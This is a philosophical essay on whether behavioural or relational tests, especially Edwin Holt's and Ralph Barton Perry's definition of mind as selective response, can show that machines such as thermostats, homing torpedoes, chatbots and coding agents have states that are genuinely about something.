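# Can a behavioural or relational test tell us whether machines have genuine intentionality?

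## What would it be for a machine's states to be about something?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about icebergs, while an iceberg is not about anything. Hopes, fears, memories and perceptions also have this property, as do sentences, maps and films. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that medieval philosophers took the word from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. It has no special tie to intending to do something. An intention to buy milk is about milk, but so is the belief that milk is cheap. The content of a state or sentence is what it represents, for instance that it is raining.

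Philosophers arguing about intentionality have mostly used people and animals as examples, but machines now raise the same problem. A chess program has inner states that vary with the position on the board, and people naturally talk about what the program "wants" or "believes". Philosophers disagree about whether any such state is really about anything, and about whether anyone could find out by watching what the machine does. In the early twentieth century, the American philosophers Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry located mind in an organism's selective response to the objects around it. If they were right, the contents of a mind are open to public inspection, and a machine's may be too.

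### Brentano's thesis

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, a German philosopher who published *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* in 1874. Brentano wanted to establish psychology as a science of its own, so he needed to mark off its subject matter. He proposed that every mental phenomenon has an object, since anyone who judges must affirm or deny something and anyone who loves must love something, and that no physical phenomenon is like this. Later philosophers compressed this into the thesis that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have an object and nothing else does. For Brentano it was one of six marks, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano*. Another was that mental phenomena seem to take up no space.

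Many people have read Brentano's thesis as an argument that the mind cannot be the brain. If every thought has intentionality and no physical thing does, then no thought is a physical thing, and a machine made only of physical parts could not think. Crane, in *Brentano on intentionality*, argues that this misreads Brentano. By "physical phenomena" Brentano meant appearances such as colours, sounds and warmth, so he was classifying what appears in experience, not everything that exists, and he never used his criterion against physicalism (the view that everything is physical). The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm introduced that use in the 1950s. If Crane is right, the thesis as Brentano held it implies nothing about machines.

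### What any account has to explain

Three features make aboutness hard to explain in terms of ordinary relations between things.

A thought can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar, but people have believed in Poseidon, and someone can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one. Dennett and Haugeland point out that such a person wants a diamond, not the idea of one, since they already have the idea. Nor can belief in Poseidon and belief in Santa Claus have the same "nothing" as their object, since the beliefs plainly differ. Brentano is often credited with this puzzle because of his phrase "intentional inexistence", but on Crane's reading the phrase meant that the object exists *in* the mental act. Brentano raised the problem of missing objects in 1911, when he observed that one house can be larger than another only if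 both exist, whereas only the thinker has to exist for a thought to have an object. He concluded that thinking of something is at most "quasi-relational".

A thought can also be false, which is different from being about something that doesn't exist. The belief that London is in France is about a real city but is wrong about it. In the sense in which smoke means fire, there is no smoke without fire, so smoke can't be a false sign of fire. But people can use the word "fire" when nothing is burning, because they are lying, mistaken, or discussing what to do if there were a fire. Philosophers call it misrepresentation when a state's content is false of the situation that caused it. The capacity to misrepresent is a demanding standard for machines, because a state that merely accompanies its cause, as smoke does, has not yet been shown capable of error.

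Finally, a thought presents its object in one way rather than another. Suppose Jones is the Mad Strangler, but his neighbours do not know it. Anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whatever they think. But a neighbour who believes that Jones is harmless does not, in any ordinary sense, believe that the Mad Strangler is harmless. The German logician Gottlob Frege explained such cases by distinguishing the thing a name refers to from the way the name presents it, which he called the name's sense. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for Venus, and a person can rationally believe that Hesperus is shining while doubting that Phosphorus is.

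Chisholm turned these features into tests on sentences. Normally, one may infer ∃*x* *Fx* ("something is *F*") from a sentence of the form *Fa* ("*a* is *F*"), and one may swap two names for the same thing without making a true sentence false. Neither step is valid in reports of belief, which also leave open whether the believed sentence is true. The tests pick out belief well, but they do not define intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives counterexamples in both directions. "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" implies that Cicero denounced him, though knowledge is surely about something. Statements of natural law do not allow such swaps either, although laws are not about anything in Brentano's sense. It is a law that copper conducts electricity, but even if every conductor in the universe happened to lie within a mile of a beetle, it would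 not be a law that copper lies within a mile of a beetle.

### Three neighbouring questions

It is easy to confuse the question of whether a machine's states are about anything with the question of whether the machine is conscious. In the sense that causes the most trouble, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would say that explaining aboutness does not by itself explain consciousness in this sense, and some think that sensations can be conscious without being about anything. But important dissenters tie the mental to consciousness. John Searle holds that a state unavailable to consciousness is not genuinely mental, Galen Strawson takes conscious experience to be the true criterion of the mental, and Brentano denied that there are unconscious mental acts. If Searle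 is right, no test of a machine's behaviour can establish that it has beliefs unless the test also establishes something about consciousness. His view has a serious drawback, though, because much of what cognitive science studies never reaches consciousness and would stop counting as mental. It seems reasonable to treat the two questions separately, though doing so is itself a philosophical position.

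Intelligence, which is how well a system solves problems, is also different from intentionality. A foolish belief is still about something. For example, a man who believes the number 7 wants to harm him is thinking about 7. Conversely, a device might solve hard problems by manipulating symbols that mean something only to the people who read them.

A sentence that a machine prints usually means something in English, but this does little to show that the machine's own states are about anything. "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon because English speakers use those words to talk about him, and it would mean the same if a monkey had typed it. Philosophers say that such sentences, like maps and road signs, have derived intentionality, because their meaning comes from the people who make or use them. Original intentionality is not derived in this way. Human thoughts are the usual example,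 although Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between the two kinds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between words and minds in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They discuss an argument that a language model's words have meaning because of the function those words perform, and they reply that even if the argument works, it does not justify attributing mental properties to the model.

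A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict text. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next piece, and training adjusts the numbers so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A chatbot built on such a model receives a message, produces a reply piece by piece and stops. An agent runs the model in a loop. Software treats some of the model's outputs as commands, carries them out (for example, by searching the web or editing a file) and feeds the results back in as text until the task is finished or someone stops it. People still set the goals and limits. The difference between chatbots and agents matters for behavioural tests because a chatbot's behaviour consists entirely of text,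 while an agent changes things outside the conversation and then has to respond to the results.

### Signs and definitions

A proposed test for mind may be a constitutive criterion, which is an account of what having a mind or a particular thought consists in, or an evidential criterion, which is only a sign of it. Hertzberg notes in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* that "How does one know?" is typically a request for evidence, which Wittgenstein sometimes called "symptoms", and not for a criterion in the stricter sense.

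One way to tell a constitutive claim from a claim of correlation is to try denying the conclusion. *Psychological Concepts, Explication, and Ordinary Language* opens with a man called Jones who shows all the symptoms of anger but may not be angry. Doubting his anger makes sense if the symptoms are evidence of it, but not if being angry consists in showing them. A constitutive claim therefore closes a question that a correlation leaves open. Putnam makes the point with light in *The nature of mental states*. Someone who says that light is always correlated with electromagnetic radiation still has to say what light is, but someone who says that light *is* electromagnetic radiation does not.

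Something can be a reliable sign of a condition without defining it. In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) uses the example of polio to argue against logical behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about minds translates into talk about actual and possible behaviour. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After researchers found the virus, doctors said that some patients who had shown every symptom had not had polio. Putnam argues that this did not change the meaning of "polio", which had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, whatever it turned out to be. He thinks pain is similar, because it is normally the cause of wincing and crying out, and a cause is not made up of its effects. To show that pain can occur without this behaviour, he imagines "super-spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince or groan, and who mention their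 agonies, if at all, in a pleasant voice.

*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* offers behaviourists a reply. On its version of behaviourism, a difference in state of mind need only make some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, so someone in pain need not groan. This seems right about the super-spartans, because they will still admit to pain on occasion. It does less to support defining states of mind by behaviour. Polio also makes a discoverable difference to its victims, but the disease is not the same thing as that difference. Still, Putnam chose pain, which has a feel that a person can conceal. It is less obvious that a belief about the weather involves anything similar to conceal, so a behavioural definition of belief might work even if one of pain does not.

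Language has long been the favourite sign of thought. René Descartes held that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the only reliable outward sign of it, and he was confident that no machine could do so. Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator, exchanging typed messages, tries to tell a machine from a person. As Freire and colleagues stress, Turing did not claim that success would be logically sufficient for thought. Both men treated conversation as evidence, and for centuries it was good evidence because only people could hold one. Language models can now do so too, and they learned to by predicting text that people had written. Fluent conversation is therefore weaker evidence of thought than it used to be, though this does not show that language models have no thoughts.

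### Where content might come from

Most proposals about what gives a state its content belong to one of three families, and the families can overlap.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other inner states. In Protevi's (2016) example for students, pain might be whatever detects damage, starts avoidance and calls for help, so it need not involve a brain. A machine with the right internal organisation would have the state.

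Interpretationists hold that having certain beliefs and desires consists in being a system that others can predict well, or make sense of, by ascribing those beliefs and desires to it. Dennett's version is based on the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. His standard example is a chess program.

A relational criterion fixes content by a system's relations to things outside it. These may be relations to the things that cause its states, the things it responds to, or the history that gave its parts their functions. Holt's definition of mind as selective response is a relational criterion, and he meant it to be constitutive.

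Relational accounts draw support from content externalism, the view that what a state is about depends partly on the system's surroundings or history. The best-known argument for it is Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps, which people there also call "water", is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. At a time before anyone knew any chemistry, an Earthling and her double on Twin Earth are alike inside (ignoring the water in their bodies) and make the same movements and sounds. Yet when the Earthling says "water" she is talking about H₂O, and her double is talking about XYZ. Putnam's case was about the meaning of words, and other externalists have extended his conclusion to thoughts.

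Dennett and Haugeland describe a machine version of Putnam's example, which they call "the poor man's Twin-Earth". An American drinks machine goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. It is then shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal. Nothing inside the machine changes, but accepting a quarter-balboa, which was a mistake in the United States, is now correct, and accepting a quarter is now a mistake. The example is less clean than Putnam's because the coins around the machine and its owners' purposes change together. Dennett and Haugeland attribute the difference to the owners' purposes. Whichever is responsible, a list of the machine's internal states and movements would be the same in both countries, so no one could tell from that list alone which coin the state was about.

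## What does it mean to define mind by selective response?

Holt and Perry apply the same account to people and animals as to the drinks machine. They hold that an investigator who wants to know what a creature has in mind should study its body together with its surroundings, and that there is nothing else hidden to look for.

### What the New Realists rejected

Holt and Perry both taught at Harvard and belonged to a group of six American philosophers who became known as the New Realists. According to *The New Realists*, the movement reached maturity in 1912, when the six published a joint volume. They held that ordinary things exist whether or not anyone knows about them, and that a mind can know them directly, without inner copies. They were arguing against two older views of the mind. Descartes had treated mind and body as separate substances, one that thinks and one that takes up space,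 which made it hard to explain how either could affect the other. Idealists had avoided that problem by holding that reality depends on minds.

They took their view of consciousness from the psychologist and philosopher William James. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutral Monism* (2005) explains, James wrote in 1904 that consciousness was "the name of a nonentity". He thought that when someone sees a sheet of paper, there is a single item, not the paper plus an act of awareness. That item counts as physical or mental depending on which of its connections someone traces.

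In *Present Philosophical Tendencies*, first published in 1912, Perry (1929) attacked the idea of a "subcutaneous" mind, a private region inside the skin that only its owner can inspect. He found it odd that outsiders could so safely infer what was inside such a mind if the shell around it was impenetrable. He compared the mind to property. A man who adds up his wealth as he acquires it can report the total more easily than anyone else, and he can mislead the tax assessor, but nobody concludes that only an owner can know his wealth. Similarly, someone who watches a companion out of the corner of their eye may hide what they are attending to, but a better-equipped observer could still find the facts in their eye and nerves. Perry accepted that introspection is the best way to collect examples of what is in a mind, but he thought it the worst way to find out what being in a mind consists in.

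Bodily sensations are a harder case for Perry. He granted that he alone could feel his own heart palpitate, because no one else's nerves run to his heart. But he argued that others know the quality of a palpitation from their own case and can see whose heart it is, so they can combine the two. Many philosophers would reply that knowing about a sensation is not the same as having it. They may be right, but their reply concerns what it is like to be in a state, and doesn't show that outsiders can't discover what the state is about.

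The New Realists replaced the hidden mind with a relation. Perry thought it no more mysterious that Mars is both a body and something in his mind than that his uncle is also his father's brother. The planet has one set of relations to the sun and another to the person looking at it. Holt compared the organism to a navigator's searchlight, which picks out part of the surroundings without creating any of it. Charles Morris sympathised with much of this but pointed out a gap in it in *Six Theories of Mind* (1932). When someone stands on a weighing scale, the pointer's position depends on that person's body, whether or not anyone notices it. Colours might similarly depend on the perceiver's body while being independent of anyone's mind, in which case the organism does more than select from its surroundings.

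Calling mind a relation also leaves open which relation it is. Perry complained that James and his allies had never made this clear, and that until someone did, realists could not claim to have improved much on idealism. Holt answered that the relation is one of response.

### Holt's definition of behaviour

In *Response and Cognition I* (1915), Holt argued that psychologists were making a mistake that physicists had given up. People once explained a falling body by a series of states, each causing the next, like beads on a string. Since nothing in one state showed why the next had to follow, they postulated a hidden force to keep the series going. Physicists did better when they asked what the body was doing. It was moving towards the centre of the earth, with an acceleration that we would now write as *GM*/*r*², where *M* is the earth's mass, *r* is the distance to its centre and *G* is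 a constant. A measuring stick beside the body, or a floor beneath it, makes no difference to the formula. Psychologists, he thought, were still describing a chain of nerve impulses and muscle twitches, finding that something was missing, and postulating "consciousness" to fill the gap.

Holt proposed instead to ask what the organism is doing, and to answer by finding the object of which its behaviour is a "constant function". He meant that the behaviour changes with the object according to a fixed rule, as the acceleration of a falling body changes with its distance from the earth. The phrase is misleading today because in mathematics a constant function is one whose value never changes.

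He built his definition of behaviour in three steps. The first is that behaviour releases stored energy. A hammer supplies the energy that moves a nail, whereas an animal gets its energy from food it has already digested, and the stimulus only releases it.

Next, Holt dropped the immediate stimulus from the account, meaning whatever is acting on the sense organs at that moment, such as light on the retina. In very simple cases, behaviour depends on it fairly directly. But as reflexes become integrated, or start to work together as one system, the correlation between behaviour and the immediate stimulus weakens until no one can find it. The animal's behaviour then makes sense only in relation to the distant object, which may even be in the past. Holt's example was a photograph of a motor race, which is a mottled piece of paper but also a record of the cars. He thought a description of the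 photograph that left out the cars would miss the point.

Finally, behaviour differs from an explosion because it continues to depend on something outside the organism. A match determines when gunpowder explodes, but after that everything depends on the amount, quality and arrangement of the powder. Damp air affects the explosion only by getting into the powder. When a hen clucks at a hawk, however, what she does continues to depend on the hawk. Holt combined these points by defining behaviour as any process of release that is "a function of factors external to the mechanism released".

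Each requirement rules out something the other allows. A falling stone moves with reference to something outside it but releases no stored energy of its own, while gunpowder releases stored energy without reference to anything outside it. Holt said he knew of nothing that met both requirements until animals with integrated reflexes evolved, and he thought evolution had "turned a corner" at that point. This fits badly with one of his own examples of behaviour, a plant that turns its leaves to face the sun, since a plant has no nervous system to integrate. His definition mentions neither nerves nor life. Holt deliberately wrote "any process", confident that only organisms would qualify.

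### Finding the object by taking things away

Holt proposed finding out which external thing behaviour depends on by removing the candidates one at a time. A river, for example, meanders in all directions on its way to the sea. Holt argued that removing the sea would leave the river's course the same, but removing the next lower stretch of ground would change it. So it is more accurate to say that the river always flows to the next lower level than to say that it flows towards the sea.

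The hen is more interesting because her object has two parts. She has seen a hawk and is clucking to her chicks. If someone shoots the hawk or takes away the chicks, she stops. Holt concluded that she is responding to a situation that involves both, not to either one alone. Biologists still find this pattern. *Decoding the chaffinch "rain" call* found that wild chaffinches gave this call earlier and much more often after hearing recordings of a predator, and were also more likely to give it when a female was visible nearby. *Social environment predicts alarm calling in Eurasian magpies* (Kuspiel, Bebbington and Kingma, 2026) compared how wild magpies reacted to model predators in different social settings. These studies found changes in how often birds call, not the strict regularity that Holt had in mind, so a modern version of his criterion would have to allow for probabilities.

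Holt's last example is a man walking past Holt's window. The man is better described as walking to the theatre, since he would take the same route if the window were bricked up. But he may be a journalist whose movements are adjusted to the society column he will write about the audience. Holt said only that "further investigation is needed". One could, for example, cancel the play and see whether the man still came for the audience, or send the fashionable crowd to a concert and see whether he followed.

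A modern experimenter could test this with two comparisons, though Holt himself did not describe them. The first changes the object the hen may be responding to while keeping the stimulation of her sense organs the same, for instance by replacing the hawk with a model that casts the same image on her retina. The second keeps the object the same and changes the stimulation, by showing her the real hawk from the side, further off, or in poor light. If her response changes in the first comparison but not in the second, she is responding to the hawk. If it changes only in the second, she is responding only to a pattern of light.

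Real animals often do badly when only the object changes. The magpies called at models and the chaffinches at loudspeakers. No creature could pass an unlimited version of this comparison, because an animal learns about objects only through its senses. Its response at any time depends on its constitution and on all the stimulation it has received so far. If the experimenter keeps both the same, the response must stay the same too, whatever object is there. The comparison is fair only if the experimenter fixes the stimulus for a moment and then lets the animal carry on. A hen that looks again, moves closer and stops clucking at the model is responding to hawks in a way that a hen that never stops clucking is not.

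### From behaviour to content

Holt turned this theory of behaviour into a theory of mind in *Response and Cognition II*, the sequel published in the same year. He observed that when people are conscious of a thing, their movements are adjusted to it, and to just those features of it that they are conscious of. He extended this even to hallucination. Neuber (2025) recounts that trouble over this kind of perceptual error helped bring about a rival school called Critical Realism. Since the object of behaviour and the object of consciousness always seemed to coincide, Holt said that he could see no distinction between them, so on his view the content of consciousness is the thing responded to.

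Holt explains the rest of the mind in the same terms. For him, the knower is the body, and the will is what the body does about the object. When a man avoids draughts, his avoiding them is both the behaviour and the volition. A boy goes fishing because his behaviour has become integrated enough to respond to such things as fish in a pond, and the fish are what his thought is about. Holt saw no need for an "idea of the end" that pulls the boy towards the water.

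Holt meant this as a constitutive claim, as his criticism of the biologist Bethe makes clear. Bethe had described the complex behaviour of ants and bees in detail and then denied that they were conscious, arguing that reflexes explained everything. In Holt's view, Bethe had been describing consciousness without realising it, like someone who examines every wheel of a watch and decides that it cannot be a timepiece because no wheel has time in it.

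But the argument does not establish the claim, because two things that always coincide need not be one thing, as Putnam's example of light showed. Holt also made the coincidence hard to disprove by counting muscle tone and readiness to move as behaviour. If someone sits still and thinks about Paris, Holt can always suppose that some slight readiness is directed at Paris. His better argument is that the response relation already supplies a content, a will and a knower, so there is no need to posit a separate mental subject. This is a reason to prefer the simpler theory, not a proof of it, and Holt himself expected that later discoveries might force him to revise his definition.

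Holt also needed to explain attention, because a body responds to many things at once. When a man walks to a business meeting, his legs adjust to the pavement and his balance to the slope, but he is thinking about the meeting. Holt argued that smaller responses become parts of larger ones, and that people attend to the most comprehensive field they are responding to at the time. If the man stops thinking about the meeting, he can attend to walking, then to taking a single step, then to keeping his balance, and finally to the pressure on the soles of his feet. At each stage his response takes in less of the world. Holt called the things that the smaller responses deal with "co-conscious". They are still contents and still outside the body, but the man would not say he was thinking about them.

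This accounts neatly for habits. A child learning to walk attends to every step, while an adult can walk and think about something else, yet attend to walking again at will. The encyclopedia entry *Holt, Edwin Bissell (1873–1946)* objects that notions like "integration" and "capacity to respond" brought back the subjectivity that Holt wanted to remove. That seems too harsh, because an experimenter can test whether a creature can coordinate its responses to a larger situation, just as people test whether a dog can open a gate.

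### Perry's condition and what the account gains

Perry defined the content of a mind as the part of the environment that is "taken account of by the organism in serving its interests". Holt's definition of behaviour does not mention interests. Perry gave the example of an amoeba, which, when it touches something solid, pushes out part of its body towards the object and moves to it, gaining a surface to creep on. The object also has a colour and a chemical composition, but the amoeba responds to its solidity, which is the feature that helps it. On Perry's definition, solidity is therefore what the amoeba has in mind. Experimenters can be more exact with more complex animals. They can make it useful for the animal to notice a difference, then reduce the difference until the animal fails to notice it. Perry implied that nothing would then be left to interpret.

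Perry held that a complete mind consists of interests, a nervous system that serves them, and the parts of the environment with which it deals. In a note he later added to his book, he called Holt's work the ablest statement of the theory, with special emphasis on its physiological side, so he evidently saw no conflict between their versions.

The main advantage of defining mind by selective response is that ordinary research can establish what a creature has in mind. The definition also explains why nobody finds a thought about hawks by opening a skull, since the hawk is outside it. Perry said that people look for content inside the body and then announce that it is missing. The definition also makes better sense of everyday dealings. When one person pays another for a loaf of bread, each can see what the other has in mind because the bread is on the counter between them.

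Holt's version also avoids other behaviourists' mistake of identifying the stimulus with the object known. John Dewey objected in *Knowledge and Speech Reaction* (1922) that this was contrary to the facts, but Holt had already separated the two. Tonneau (2011), in *Holt's Realism*, a modern defence of the theory, notes that the influential psychologists Edward Tolman and James Gibson were Holt's students. Related ideas are still current. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, describes a view on which intentionality is a capacity for behaviour meaningfully directed at some situation.

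### Bode's objections

Bode, in *The Nature of the Psychical* (1917), agreed that philosophers should approach consciousness through behaviour, but he thought Holt had chosen the wrong feature of it. He objected that gunpowder reacts specifically to a spark, and an anvil to a hammer. He was quoting an older definition of Holt's, which required only that the reaction to one thing differ from the reaction to anything else. The 1915 definition excludes both cases, because the course of the explosion depends on the state of the powder, and the energy in the anvil comes from the hammer.

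Bode's more serious objection was that every response has a long chain of causes. Light leaves the sun, bounces off the hawk, crosses the farmyard and strikes the hen's eye. If the hen is responding to one of these causes, why say it is the hawk rather than the sun or the light at her eye? Bode thought any choice would be arbitrary. He said a merely mechanical reaction has an object only because "an obliging bystander" supplies one.

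Tonneau answers part of this. He argues that links in a causal chain do not compete, because an early event causes a late one by causing the events in between. So Holt can say that the hawk causes the clucking without denying that light and nerve impulses do too. But this shows only that the hawk is one of the causes, and Bode wanted to know what makes it special. The best reply is Holt's own test, provided that we use it to find both which changes stop the response and which leave it the same. Destroying the egg from which the hawk hatched would have prevented the clucking, but the hen would respond in the same way to a hawk from any other egg. She would also do so under a lamp, or if the light reached her eye from another angle. The hawk is what has to stay the same, and a bystander who says so is reporting a fact about the hen. The reply is weaker when two candidates always occur together,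 because then no one can change one and keep the other.

Bode also thought that Perry's appeal to "interests" led to a dilemma. Either an organism really serves its interests, in which case its behaviour is not mechanical, or its behaviour is mechanical and an observer is reading the interests into it. Bode proposed instead that conscious behaviour is controlled with reference to a future result. Someone untangling a fishing line can never leave the rest to reflexes, because each move depends on how the line should end up.

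Perry had a good answer available, since he said he was using "interest" mainly in a biological sense. Some natural processes isolate, protect and renew themselves, and they may do so entirely mechanically. Bode's own account of learning supports Perry. When a flame burns a child's fingers, it changes the child's nervous system, and the child then draws back from the next flame before it burns. This response guards against a future injury, but past events are enough to explain it. An observer still has to decide what counts as protecting or renewing an organism, though biologists make such decisions all the time.

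### Morris's objections

Morris doubted that the 1915 definition separates behaviour from other releases of energy. A knee jerk and a cat stalking a bird might differ only in complexity. A piece of iron changes as it passes through hotter and colder surroundings, so factors outside it control what happens to it. Even gunpowder is a less clear case than Holt thought, because the heat of the first grains sets off the rest. If we draw the boundary around a single grain, its explosion depends on something external. Morris concluded that either the definition is inadequate or every release of energy is a bit of mind.

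Holt can answer the examples better than the general point. The iron mostly takes in heat rather than releasing stored energy. Each grain of powder burns according to its own composition once its neighbours have lit it, so the neighbours do only what the match did. Holt could accept the knee jerk as a borderline case, since he held that behaviour develops gradually out of reflexes. But if the difference is gradual, he exaggerated when he spoke of a corner in evolution, and his definition covers anything that meets it, living or not.

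Morris also objected that the definition includes too much in the mind. When a room slowly grows warmer, the body of someone reading there adjusts from the start, but the reader notices nothing until the change is fairly large. The stomach responds to food, and the body constantly corrects its posture. If every object of response is a content of consciousness, Morris said, the field of consciousness becomes unbelievably large.

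Holt distinguishes levels of response to handle this case. The early warming is a content, but of a minor response rather than the comprehensive one that determines what the reader attends to. He had also insisted in an earlier book that we can confirm by reflection only a small part of what is in consciousness. Morris found this reasonable "within limits" but still unconvincing, because being conscious of something seems to require at least that it be present to someone. His objection is stronger if the theory is about consciousness than if it is only about aboutness, since a state could be about the temperature of a room without anyone being aware of it, though a defender of Holt would still have to accept that digestion is about food.

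Tonneau avoids this result by requiring more than Holt did. Bright light causes changes in the eyes, and even the brain, of a man in a coma, yet the man is not aware of the room. Tonneau suggests that this is because the room is not causally linked to the whole set of the man's dispositions to behave. An object someone is conscious of can affect what they say, where they walk and what they reach for, while the slow warming of a room affects little except the circulation and the sweat glands. This seems to be the right kind of restriction, and it still refers only to behaviour and its causes. But a disposition concerns what a creature would do in circumstances that may never arise, so an observer cannot identify it directly from what the creature does. Tonneau admits that his version needs an adequate theory of dispositions, and that no one has yet worked one out.

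## Do machines already meet that definition?

Holt did not believe that any machine met his definition of behaviour, but the definition does not exclude them. He wrote "any process" because he took it to be a fact about evolution, true "so far as I can learn", that nothing simpler than an organism with integrated reflexes behaves in his sense. He could not have discovered this if he had made it part of the word's meaning. So a machine that released stored energy under the continuing control of something outside it would meet Holt's definition and refute his observation.

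There were already candidates in Holt's day. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, an article from 1917, discussed the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine, which lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly. He argued that these devices do something that a candle flame does not. A flame returns to its old shape after a gust of wind, but only because the gust has stopped. A thermostat sets off a change that cancels the disturbance while it is still going on. Perry wrote this as

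*O*₁ + *E*ₐ − *O*ᵣ = *O*₁

where *O*₁ is the normal state of the system, *E*ₐ is the effect of the environment and *O*ᵣ is the system's response. If an open window would cool a house by three degrees, the furnace has to supply three degrees of warmth.

Holt's definition has no clause about where a mechanism came from, so it does not exclude a thermostat for doing this only because someone designed it to. Perry thought that the designer made no difference to what the mechanism does, since a similar mechanism might have arisen in nature, and as far as Holt's definition goes, Perry is right. The designer can still seem to matter because artefacts get their purposes from outside, while organisms seem to have their own. Nahas (2025) notes in *Organisms as Agents* that debates about purpose in living things have long centred on this contrast.

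### Holt's clauses applied

Holt's definition requires that the stimulus should not supply the energy, and that the process should go on depending on something outside the mechanism.

| System | Source of the energy | What the process goes on depending on | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | The powder | The amount, quality and arrangement of the powder | No |
| Thermostat and furnace | The furnace's fuel | The temperature at the sensor | Yes, in the simplest way |
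| Homing torpedo | Its battery or fuel | The position of whatever it homes on | Yes |
| Chatbot without tools | The power supply | Text already in the computer | Not within a single reply |
| Coding agent that reads and changes files | The power supply | The contents of the files and the results of running programs | Yes, if the files count as outside the mechanism |

The thermostat is a borderline case. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends when it grows warm, so they respond to the temperature at one point. Holt allowed for this, because he said that in the simplest cases the immediate stimulus may itself be the object. But a thermostat differs from the hen, who can look again, because it cannot check the rest of the room. Anyone who holds a lighted match under the strip can turn off the furnace in a freezing house. The furnace could also be said to depend on something inside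 the thermostat, as an explosion depends on damp only once it is in the powder. That would not separate the thermostat from the hen, since a hawk affects her only through light that enters her eye.

The torpedo meets the definition much more easily. Holt came close to designing one in *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics*. He imagined a small water-animal with an eye-spot on each side of its head, each connected by a nerve to a fin on the opposite side of its tail. Light on the right eye moves the left fin, which turns the animal to the right. Once it has turned far enough for light to reach both eyes, both fins beat and it swims straight ahead. Either reflex alone would only make it spin, but together they take it towards the light, even if the light moves. Holt contrasted this with a skyrocket, which goes wherever it is pointing. An engineer could replace the eye-spots with two underwater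 microphones and the fins with a rudder to make a torpedo that follows ships.

Holt called the arrival of this kind of response "the birth of awareness", so by his account the torpedo is aware of something. It is probably not aware of the ship as such, because a raft with a loudspeaker playing engine noise would attract it just as well.

### Chatbots and coding agents

A chatbot gets its energy from a power supply and not from the user's message, so it meets Holt's first requirement. (The electricity is not stored in the chatbot, as food energy is in an animal, but running the chatbot on a laptop's battery would remove that difference.) The second requirement is harder to meet, because once the message has arrived, the rest of the reply depends on the text of the conversation, the numbers in the network and usually some random choices, all of which are inside the computer. If the user then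 left the room, or the thing they asked about was destroyed, the reply would be the same. The reply is still not quite like an explosion, because a match determines only when the powder goes off, while a message determines much of what the reply contains.

Suppose someone types that their kitchen tap is dripping and asks what to do. The chatbot would have no basis for giving different advice if the tap were fine and they typed the same message, but its advice would change if they described the dripping tap as a blocked drain. The reply therefore depends on the text and not on the tap. Over a longer conversation the tap does have some influence, but only through the user, who tries the advice and reports what happened.

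Holt's remarks about the past suggest another way a chatbot might meet the definition. He thought that an animal can respond to a past event by way of "so-to-say stored stimuli", a phrase he took from the physiologist Charles Sherrington. Training leaves traces of an enormous amount of text in a language model's parameters. A chatbot states that Napoleon was exiled to Elba because many people wrote this, and they wrote it because it happened. So perhaps the reply is a response to the exile, as Holt's photograph is a record of the race.

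However, Holt's method of taking things away picks out the writing rather than the event. If every book had said Malta, the chatbot would say Malta, wherever Napoleon had gone. The same is true of a person who knows about Napoleon only from books, so this does not settle whether a chatbot's words refer to Napoleon. Unlike a chatbot without tools, though, a person who becomes suspicious can check the archives.

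A coding agent can look again at what it is working on. If a programmer asks it to repair a program that calculates wages wrongly, it opens the files, changes a line, runs the program and reads the result, and it tries something else if the wages are still wrong. An experimenter could put a different fault in the file while keeping the programmer's request the same. If the agent opens the file and makes a different repair, the request alone does not explain what it did. The experimenter could also keep the fault but change how the agent finds it, for example through an error message instead of a search. If the agent then makes the same repair, it is responding to the fault and not to the particular words that led to it, which is the same pattern that would show that a hen is responding to a hawk.

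The fact that the agent receives everything as text is not a good reason to treat it differently from the hen, which receives everything as light, sound and other stimulation. A better objection is that the file is outside the mechanism only if the mechanism is the model and the software that runs it. If the mechanism is the whole computer, everything happened inside it. This objection fails for agents that work on other people's machines. Even then, the agent responds to the payroll file and not to the employees. If the file lists someone who left last year, the agent can learn of the departure only from another file or a person.

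### Purpose in a torpedo

Engineers and physiologists reached a similar view of machines during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says this work led to a short essay by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

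Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified an object's behaviour only by its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure. They separated active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. This is close to Holt's first requirement. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

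They did not think all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose too, but people can also fire it at random. By contrast, they described a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as "intrinsically purposeful".

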